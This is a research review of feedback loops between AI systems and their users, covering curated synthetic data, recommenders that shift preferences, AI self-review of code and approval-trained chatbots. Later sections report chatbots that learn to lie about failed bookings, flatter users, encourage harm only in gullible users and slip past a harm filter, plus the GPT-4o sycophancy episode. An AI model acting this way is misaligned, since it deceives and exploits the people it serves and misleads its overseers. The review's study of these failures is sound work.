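
To study real users, the team used WildChat, a public record of conversations on a site that offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over 12 months, though GPT-4 was missing for four of those months. The team removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.

They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with narrow concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. The main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest branch containing two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. The score is near 1 if that branch is usually most of the tree, which means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 if all the concepts are the same. They limited the main analysis to the 2.5% of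 concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

The first hypothesis was that this diversity falls over time. For value-laden concepts, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. For all concepts together, it fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different kinds of work to the cheaper and more expensive models, but they don't think this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

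Their second hypothesis was that diversity turns downwards when a new version replaces an old one. They tested this with a regression kink design, which fits one curve before the switch and another after it and checks whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. The reasoning is that most other influences change gradually and wouldn't produce a sharp bend. On the main measure, the slope changed significantly for the worse at all three switches in the data. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, however, one alternative measure pointed towards greater diversity.

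A change in who was using the site could cause such a bend, so the team also followed individual heavy users and controlled for language, date, conversation length and other factors. Each of six regressions estimated the effect of an additional version change on a user's diversity:

| Measure of diversity | Direction | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden concepts (the main measure) | Down | 0.070 |
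| Lineage, all concepts | Down | 0.495 |
| Lineage, without templated messages | Down | 0.353 |
| Depth in the tree | Down | 0.983 |
| Spread over topics | Down | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations | Down | 0.030 |

Only the last two estimates are significant at the usual 5% level, and Qiu and colleagues had treated both as secondary because these estimates ignore how closely topics are related. All six estimates are in the same direction, but they describe overlapping sets of users and messages, so they aren't independent confirmations. The team describes the results as moderate support.

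Even an undisputed drop at a version change would not establish the loop, because a new version can differ from the old one in its abilities, its tone and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could narrow what people bring up. The hypothesis requires that the new version had learned beliefs that the old one reinforced. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what the versions learned from, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that training may not have used WildChat conversations. They assume that WildChat users resemble other users closely enough for this not to matter. Three switches are also too few to compare versions that learned from new human data with versions that changed for other reasons.

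The measure is also only an indirect indicator of belief. A person who asks about abortion law every day has a low score whatever their opinion of it, and users could come to agree completely while discussing as many topics as ever. The team calls its evidence preliminary and proposes randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

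### When retraining makes a difference

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen's model, which is about style and not belief, leads to a milder conclusion. It represents a writer's style as a set of probabilities over features such as word choices and sentence patterns. Each writer *i* has a preferred style *r*ᵢ and moves gradually towards a compromise between that preference and the model's current style *q*:

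target = (1 − λ) rᵢ + λ q

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures the pressure to conform (and is unrelated to the trust values in the lock-in model). The developer then updates the model towards the average of what its users write.

Retraining affects writers only if they adapt to the current model. If their targets are fixed, as they might be for people who learned a house style once and stick to it, changes to the model don't affect their writing. If they all adapt to the same degree, retraining changes the style they move toward but not how far apart they remain. Thejaswi and colleagues prove that, in this case, the gap between any two writers ends at (1 − λ) times its original size with or without retraining.

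Take two writers who prefer to end 90% and 30% of their messages with "Thanks", a model that starts at 80%, and λ = 0.5:

| Situation | First writer | Second writer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Model that never changes | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Model retrained on both writers | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Separate model for each writer | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

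The fixed model halves the gap and raises the average from 60% to 70%. Retraining returns the average to 60%, because the writers' own preferences keep pulling the model back. Here the loop corrects the model's original lean, the opposite of what happens in the lock-in model.

The difference comes from what the two models assume about people. Thejaswi and colleagues' writers have a fixed preference that influences them equally in every round. In the lock-in model, people's own evidence gains strength too slowly to keep up with the echo. In the version of the sign-off example where habits followed the last data set, people had no fixed preference, and "Thanks" took over.

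The milder result also requires a model that accurately reproduces its users' average. Glickman and Sharot's network turned 53% into 65%, and an assistant that always suggests the most common option would also distort the average. Writers differ in how readily they conform. In simulations of 100 writers with varying degrees of conformity, Thejaswi and colleagues found that less diversity remained when the shared model was retrained than when it never changed.

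Separate models for each writer preserve variety in style. At the end of the simulations, diversity was three times as high with complete personalisation as with a common model (0.171 against 0.057 on the study's scale). For beliefs, Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, though, a person alone with a personal AI reaches the threshold only if λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, so at least one of the two must give the other more weight than itself.

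Some convergence is useful, since shared conventions make writing easier to read. Thejaswi and colleagues argue that it will go too far, and their argument doesn't depend on retraining. A writer who conforms gains clarity and gives up some individuality, but also makes everyone else's writing a little less distinctive and has no reason to consider that loss. Suppose that, in their formula, the reward for clarity is 3, the penalty for departing from one's own style is 1, and the value of standing out is 2. Each writer then does best by moving halfway to the model's style, although the group would be better off if nobody moved. Their measure of diversity ends at a quarter of its best level. These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

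In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) suggest that people who rely on a model to think for them may lose some of the skill that made their writing useful as training data. Their three equations link human ability, data quality and model capability. With little reliance on AI, all three grow. With moderate reliance and outside correction, they level off. With heavy reliance, human ability and data quality decline, and the model settles into a state of low diversity. Wu, Kang and colleagues present this as a framework, not a validated model, and they chose the settings to illustrate each outcome. One testable prediction is that people's own text should become less varied as they rely more on AI.

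These models differ most in whether they assume that people keep preferences of their own, and that assumption could be tested directly. Researchers could give people a biased assistant for some months, take it away, and see whether their writing and opinions return to what they were before. A full return would favour the view that human data keep correcting the AI model. If people's writing and opinions did not change back, the next AI model would learn the shifted habits as the human norm.

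## What happens when users choose the outputs that are kept

People don't publish everything a model gives them. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each prompt, and users request a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public data set of Midjourney pictures, contains only those that users picked this way. This selection, called curation, changes the text route because the next model learns only from outputs that somebody kept. It also involves the behaviour route if people's tastes depend on what models have shown them.

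### A reward that nobody computes

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, divide each round into three steps. The current model generates *K* candidates, a user keeps one, and the next model trains on what users kept. A number r(x), the reward, represents how much users like output *x*. The user keeps candidate *x* with probability

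e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over the K candidates)

If two candidates differ in reward by 0.1, the user picks the better one 52.5% of the time, barely more often than chance.

When *K* is large, the candidates are a representative sample of the model's output, and the share of each output changes to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's output)

The average is the same for every output, so it cancels when two outputs are compared. Suppose a model produces outputs A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds of A by e^0.1, or about 1.105. After 20 rounds the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, and A makes up 88% of the output. With four candidates A's share is 82%, and with two it is 73%, because small sets often contain only A or only B and give the user no choice.

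After *t* rounds with large *K*, each output's original share has been multiplied by e^(t·r), apart from a common factor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model on human ratings, maximises average reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. Its solution multiplies each original share by e^(r/β), again apart from a common factor. So *t* rounds of curation have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/*t*, and the penalty gets weaker every round. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, since the model has no access to the reward or to the rejected candidates. It is trained only to minimise log loss on the outputs that people kept, so the reward affects it only through their choices.

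For any *K* of at least two, they prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest e^r)

The rise continues until every remaining output has the highest reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, and the rest disappear. Curation can therefore make a rare output common if users prefer it. An output that starts at 1% of the total with a reward advantage of 0.1 reaches half of the total after 46 rounds. A rare output that users like even slightly less than the others eventually disappears.

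The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, using an image classifier in place of users. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and the classifier's scores determined which 2,500 to keep. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class shares still grew more unequal over time, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the shares stayed roughly even.

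The people who choose may be unrepresentative too. LAION-Aesthetics, a data set for training image models, includes synthetic pictures selected by a reward model trained on human ratings. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to the documentation for those ratings, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, rich countries. Some users may choose badly on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated malicious curation on CIFAR-10 and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against it.

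### When tastes follow the model

Ferbach and colleagues hold users' tastes fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them move towards what the model shows. They describe each output by a vector of features φ(x), such as its topic or style, and users' tastes by a single preference vector *w*. The reward of an output is the match between the two, w · φ(x). Each round updates the model and then the users:

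pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) Hₜ(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) wₜ + β × (average features of the new model's output)

Here p_ref is the distribution of the reference data and η is the curated share of the training set. Hₜ(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of *x*. For large *K*, Hₜ(x) is e^(τr) divided by the average of e^(τr), where τ is the sharpness of choice (τ = 1 in the example of A and B). The rate β sets how far tastes move in each round and is different from the β in RLHF.

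Suppose A and B have unrelated features, there is no reference data, and β is 0.1. A and B start with equal shares, and A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's. This gap first narrows to 0.095, because people see almost as much of B as of A, then widens as A's share grows. After 20 rounds, A makes up 99.7% of the output, compared with 88% when tastes are fixed.

Changing tastes can also change which output wins. Suppose users prefer B by 0.1, but the model starts out producing A 70% of the time. With fixed tastes, A's share falls to 24% after 20 rounds. With β at 0.1, it falls only to 66% after three rounds. By then users have seen so much of A that they prefer it, and its share rises to over 99% by round 20. Training in this example doesn't reward the model for changing users' tastes, since it only teaches the model to copy the outputs users kept.

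In their first main result, Wei and colleagues prove that with curated synthetic data alone, any output can take over if it has a large enough early advantage. The model then produces nothing else, and users' preferences match that output exactly. For outputs with unrelated features, the proof requires the winner to start as more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users' preferences to be close to it already. In the A and B examples, the equations produce a takeover from much weaker starts, but the theorem doesn't predict the winner in those cases.

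The second result is that with enough reference data, the model and the users' preferences settle into one stable outcome wherever they start. The proven condition is again strict. It limits curated outputs to about 0.3% of the training data at a sharpness of 1, and to about one part in ten billion at a sharpness of 5, which the team used in its main experiments. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system may also settle with larger shares.

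### Experiments with images and news

The team ran the loop with simulated users. A CIFAR-10 image model generated 10,000 pictures a round, kept 5,000 according to the current preference vector, and trained on them. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. A second image model, a diffusion model, changed more slowly and reached 58% to 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote news items on four topics. When users preferred sport, it made up over 90% of the items after ten rounds.

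With 90% real photographs in the training data, both image models kept the classes nearly even, whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. This was close to guaranteed because the real photographs were evenly divided among the ten classes. Even if every generated image that users kept was of an airplane, airplanes could make up at most 19% of the training data.

The experiments also provide little evidence about changing tastes. With β at 0.01, users keep 82% of their starting preference after 20 rounds, so those who started out preferring airplanes and those who preferred cats can't have reached the same preferences. In a separate test, raising β to 0.3 slowed the takeover. Users started with the strongest possible preference for airplanes, and seeing the model's mixed output weakened it. In the A and B example, where the initial preference was weak, exposure strengthened it.

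The equations predict the direction of change much better than its speed. At a sharpness of 5, they predict 94% airplanes after one round, but the faster image model took up to 20 rounds to reach that share. At a sharpness of 1, they predict 94% after five rounds, but in the experiment the classes stayed close to balanced. One likely reason is that keeping half of the candidates can at most double a class's share, unless the same picture is kept more than once. Another is that a short round of training doesn't reproduce the data exactly. The figure of 88% after 20 rounds likewise assumes a perfect learner.

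Wei and colleagues also propose a way to protect particular classes. If a third of the training data is reference data and a class must keep at least 8% of the output, the developer can give that class 24% of the reference data, which secures the 8% even if users never choose it. With four protected classes, the method kept each above 8% after 20 rounds. It cost a third less than an evenly divided reference set that also met the target. GPT-2 didn't reproduce its training mixture accurately, and a protected news topic reached 14%, short of its 15% target.

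### More than one taste

Combining users' preferences into a single average vector removes their disagreement before the loop begins. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, equally strongly. The average favours A, so without reference data the predictor eventually produces only A, even though the minority likes B just as much.

Wei and colleagues sketch an extension in which each group chooses for itself, though they don't analyse it. With fixed tastes and large *K*, the case of two groups is easy to work out. B survives if

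e^gap > 60/40

which means a reward gap above about 0.41. With a gap of 0.1, B still disappears. With a gap of 5, the shares settle at about 60% and 40%, because users who strongly prefer B pick it out wherever it appears. So disagreement can preserve variety, but a minority with a mild preference may still lose everything. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* reaches the more general conclusion that curation by several reward functions can mitigate collapse without any real data.

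The main analysis also assumes a fixed list of possible outputs. An appendix extends it to continuous outputs under stricter conditions, but curation still only changes the frequency of things the model could already produce, whereas real users add new material. They may also tire of what they see too often, but in these equations exposure always makes an output more attractive. Lock-in is also easier to produce because the simulated users, unlike the writers in Thejaswi and colleagues' model of style, have no lasting taste of their own.

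Models may also train on one another's outputs. Wei and colleagues' *When and How Human Curation Backfires* shows that this can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of curation.

### Filters on what gets published

Editors, ranking systems and automated tests also filter what enters the public record, and may use a standard other than popularity. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* studies this with *n*-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. Its simulated writers can also look several words ahead and favour words that lead to an acceptable continuation.

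The outcome depends on the rule for publication. If writers simply publish what they generate, the text becomes shallow: a model with a short context can reproduce all of its patterns, and looking ahead no longer helps. If publication instead rewards a quality that short-context prediction can't supply, such as a proof that holds together from beginning to end, the longer patterns can persist. The paper measures what the short-context model misses as a number of bits. For a vocabulary of *s* words and a lookahead of *L* words, this number is at most

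L × log₂ s

In a matched simulation over 40 generations, it fell almost to zero under the first rule and levelled off above zero under the second.

A filter that preserves structure can still reduce variety. The paper describes repeatedly retraining a model on its own text, starting from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. Without a filter, the prose became more generic. A filter that favoured text the model could keep continuing preserved its use of longer patterns but made the writing more repetitive. The paper also notes that publication usually filters out failed attempts. This helps a model that has to imitate finished proofs or programs, but it may harm one that has to learn how people search for them.

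The paper presents its *n*-gram models as an idealised case and doesn't claim that modern language models obey the same equations. Its more hopeful result also depends on a standard that keeps requiring what the writers find difficult. A standard that adapts to their output may stop requiring it.

### AI review of AI-written code

Programmers traditionally check code before adding it to a shared project, but AI systems now do some of that reviewing. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe how such a review can become a rubber stamp. If a reviewer accepts program *c* with probability r(c), the accepted programs have the distribution

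p(c) r(c) / (average of r over the model's programs)

If a model reviews its own programs and gives them all the same score, the review doesn't change the next model's training data.

They tested four code models over five rounds of training, each on 5,000 programs that the current model had written. In one condition they accepted everything. In others they used outside checks that stayed the same throughout, requiring either that a program compile or that it meet simple rules on length and repetition. For self-review, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and they kept the top quarter. The table gives the success rate on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, with the best-scoring version of each kind of review:

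| Model | Before the loop | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every kind of review. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires outside verification, but self-review gave the best final score for three of the four models. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, two models did best with no review at all. The evidence for rubber-stamping is that one self-reviewer gave its own programs higher scores as their correctness fell. That is a reason to distrust the self-review scores, but it doesn't show that the outside checks worked better.

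For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check accepted about 90% of programs in the last round, while self-review always accepted 25%, so part of the difference in their results may come from how strict each filter was. The compile check was effective for what it tested, as 90% of the accepted programs ran, compared with 33% without review and 32% with self-review. But no person reviewed any code in the experiment, and none of the outside checks tested whether a program did what the prompt asked.

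## When training rewards a system for changing users' preferences

In the curation loop, users' tastes followed the model's output, but training did not reward the model for changing them. A system that learns from approval or engagement can be rewarded for changing users' tastes if its training adds up the reward over many interactions. Suppose a recommender earns a point for every click. If training counts only the next click, the recommender does best by showing people something they want now. If training counts a year of clicks, the recommender can also earn more points by changing what people want, because an interest that starts in January brings in clicks until December.

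Some preferences lead to more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. A platform may have more material for one interest than for another, and people with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than people with mild tastes. Making people more predictable may also increase engagement. Counting clicks doesn't penalize any of these changes, so a recommender that replaced a user's preferences entirely would still score well as long as the user kept clicking.

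### Preferences that an action can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The reward function itself never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

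- *S*, the states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement
- *A*, the system's actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives the step when in cognitive state θ

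In their main example, a system decides in each round whether to show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original views. His score for each action depends on his views at the time:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
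| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose training adds up the scores that Bob gives as he goes along. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and a recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks comes close to it. Over *H* rounds, the totals are

never show them: 10H

always show them: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two rounds, doing nothing scores 20 and showing the theories scores 0. Over three rounds, showing the theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and over ten the scores are 800 and 100. Bob's objection counts only in the first round, because from then on the person giving the scores no longer objects.

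Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the best average reward is higher after the change to the second state than without it, the change is optimal as long as the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up the reward, is long enough. If the change greatly lowers reward at first, the horizon has to be longer.

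Carroll and colleagues reject the conclusion that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. They argue that it treats scores from two different selves as amounts on a common scale. It also assumes that neither self exaggerates. If the original Bob knew how long the horizon was, he could rate his conversion at −10,000 to prevent it, and the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response.

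### Short and long horizons

Shortening the horizon to two rounds protects Bob, because the system then has too little time to make up the reward it loses at first. A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the horizon covers. Some researchers have therefore recommended myopic systems, which optimise only the current reward.

But a system with a short horizon also ignores harm that arrives later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers every later score. A myopic recommender shows a trusting user clickbait because those lower scores fall outside its horizon. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon can therefore remove one incentive to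 influence people while creating another, and no single length is safe in every case.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

The developer could also change who judges each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, none of which is satisfactory, and another example helps to explain why. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores every further step at −10. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

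| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The system converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system converts Bob even if there is only one round |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system pushes Derek into poetry, or keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system still pushes Derek into poetry |
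| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they change | The system often has to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the current step, with no regard for later ones | The system shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the developer considers right | The developer may choose badly, and the system may still push Derek into poetry |
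| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | The system often has to do nothing |

Initial reward can still lead to harm, even though the system gains nothing by changing what a person will want later. Derek currently wants to be a poet, and a system that serves that preference leaves him unhappy later. Bob's preferences can be locked in. If the developer first measures them when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the policy that scores best keeps him one. Measuring again later may not help, because by then he will give the same answer.

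ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy π only if

expected score of π ≥ expected score of doing nothing, for every θ

and among the allowed policies it picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. If all versions agree that some influence is good, the system can go ahead. The two Bobs disagree about everything, so the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

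When versions of a person disagree, giving one of them authority lets the system act against the others, while requiring agreement leaves it few actions to take. Carroll and colleagues find this problem even though they assume the developer knows every reward function and how each action changes people, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve it. A real developer would also have to estimate both.

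### Influence that people welcome

People often want to be influenced, so doing nothing isn't a neutral choice either. They use educational software and therapy chatbots because they want to change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again.

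The scores and the effects of the system's actions are the same for Diana as for Bob, so no rule that uses only these numbers can allow the trainer and forbid the conspiracy feed. Someone who approves of only the trainer must be relying on something else. People may also disagree about the trainer, since overriding Diana's wish to rest could be paternalistic.

Learning from a good argument raises the same difficulty. Someone who changes her mind about smoking will score cigarettes differently afterwards, whether evidence or a lie persuaded her. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but current methods of learning people's preferences mix beliefs, moods and lasting values together. A developer could instead score each outcome as the person would if her beliefs were correct, but then somebody has to decide which beliefs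 are correct.

### Recommenders that shift simulated users

In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a recommender would act on this incentive. They represented each simulated user's preference as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving them there. Users' preferences changed according to a model from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect the available content to satisfy.

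A recommender with a long horizon moved users' preferences far from where they began and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect.

The proposed remedy is a trust region, a set of preference changes that the developer is willing to treat as safe. Carroll and colleagues used two reference points. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences that the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores, with equal weights:

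engagement under current preferences + under initial preferences + under natural preferences

The second and third terms measure how much the user would have valued the same items if the recommender had not changed their preferences. Moving someone towards items that their earlier self would have disliked therefore lowers the total.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
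|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty corrected this. The penalised system had the highest sum, as expected, since it trained on that sum. The loss of engagement is the more useful result. Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, but the penalised system had 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system, and a company that depends on engagement might not accept that.

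These figures also assume that the developer can see users' preferences. To test the method without that knowledge, the team trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. It then trained recommenders on these simulated users and tested them on the true ones. The penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still worked. The method was less reliable for auditing systems, because it estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value, although it still ranked the two systems correctly.

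Carroll and colleagues set up the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they say that not every real setting will have this property. The trust region is also only as good as its reference points. Even a random feed can influence users' preferences, and staying close to it rules out welcome changes along with unwelcome ones.

### Language models that learn from approval

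Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, who gave some replies a thumbs up and others a thumbs down. The team then trained the model to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

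They chose four situations in which pleasing a user and helping a user can come apart:

- In conversations like therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme their views.
- When a booking tool failed, which users couldn't see, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip.
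- When users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead more often.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the last case clearly rewards the model for changing what users decide to do. Williams and colleagues call its set-up unrealistic because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and gave better ratings afterwards. In the therapy and politics cases, the model wins approval by going along with what users already want or think. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training on approval teaches models harmful ways to get it than that such training changes users' preferences. It also covers only one or two exchanges at a time; the team tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much.

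In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% gave better feedback and had descriptions that suggested independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to respond appropriately to everyone else. The descriptions didn't have to mention gullibility, because the model could learn to use other differences between the groups. Treating the groups differently earns the most approval, so training that personalises a chatbot can also teach it which users it can exploit. A developer who looked at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong, because so few users are affected.

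Several safeguards failed or only partly worked. Mixing standard safety examples into each round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, which could make a developer wrongly confident. Those tests were poor detectors anyway, since training often left the scores unchanged. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

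Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

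Asking the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much either. In its reasoning, the model almost always described the harmful reply as good for the user, although the team hadn't trained it on any written reasoning.

A language model simulated all the users, and it may reward bad advice in ways that real people wouldn't. Williams and colleagues argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since it's enough for a few real users to behave like the simulated ones. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing real evaluators of wrong answers.

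### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. After it updated the model on April 25, 2025, users complained that the new version flattered them. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

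According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before release. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial had rated it well, and the company released the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by April 29 OpenAI had withdrawn the update for free users and expected to finish withdrawing it for paying users that day.

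This is evidence from real users that approval ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the evidence doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, and it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. Users noticed the flattery and objected within days, whereas most users would never have seen the selective behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

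OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help detect flattery that users tire of, just as a longer horizon helps detect clickbait. But users who have come to like flattery will also report long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI trained a model directly on that measure, the training could reward the model for making users like flattery.

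Developers still use live feedback. Cursor, for example, was retraining Composer on users' responses in March 2026, and when the model learned to dodge penalties, the team changed the reward. This kind of correction is easier when the symptom is a drop in the number of edits than when it is a gradual change in what users want.

### Removing the incentive

Keeping horizons short is the simplest remedy, but it wasn't enough in either set of experiments. The myopic recommender still changed its users' preferences, and the chatbots learned to deceive and encourage harm over one or two exchanges.

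A more precise approach is to leave the horizon alone and stop the system from earning reward through changes in people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking part of the environment as delicate. A delicate state is hard to define a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a user's preferences may be. To score an action, the developer then calculates

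the reward if the system takes the action, but the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action

Everything else responds to the real action. In Bob's case, if the default is to do nothing, the calculation uses his original views throughout. Showing him conspiracy theories then scores −100 in every round, however long the horizon, so the system has no incentive to start showing them.

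A system with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, and a person who blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the short path if the person happens to fall in. Similarly, if Bob's friends turned him into a conspiracy theorist, a system that took his current views as its reference point would give him what he now wanted. It would do the same if its own earlier recommendations had converted him by accident.

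Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The path-specific objective slowed this preference drift but didn't stop it. It didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often.

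The method therefore also requires what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions, but they also say that stability is hard to prove. The biased writing assistants are a reason not to rely on it, because they shifted people's attitudes even though their training did not reward persuasion.

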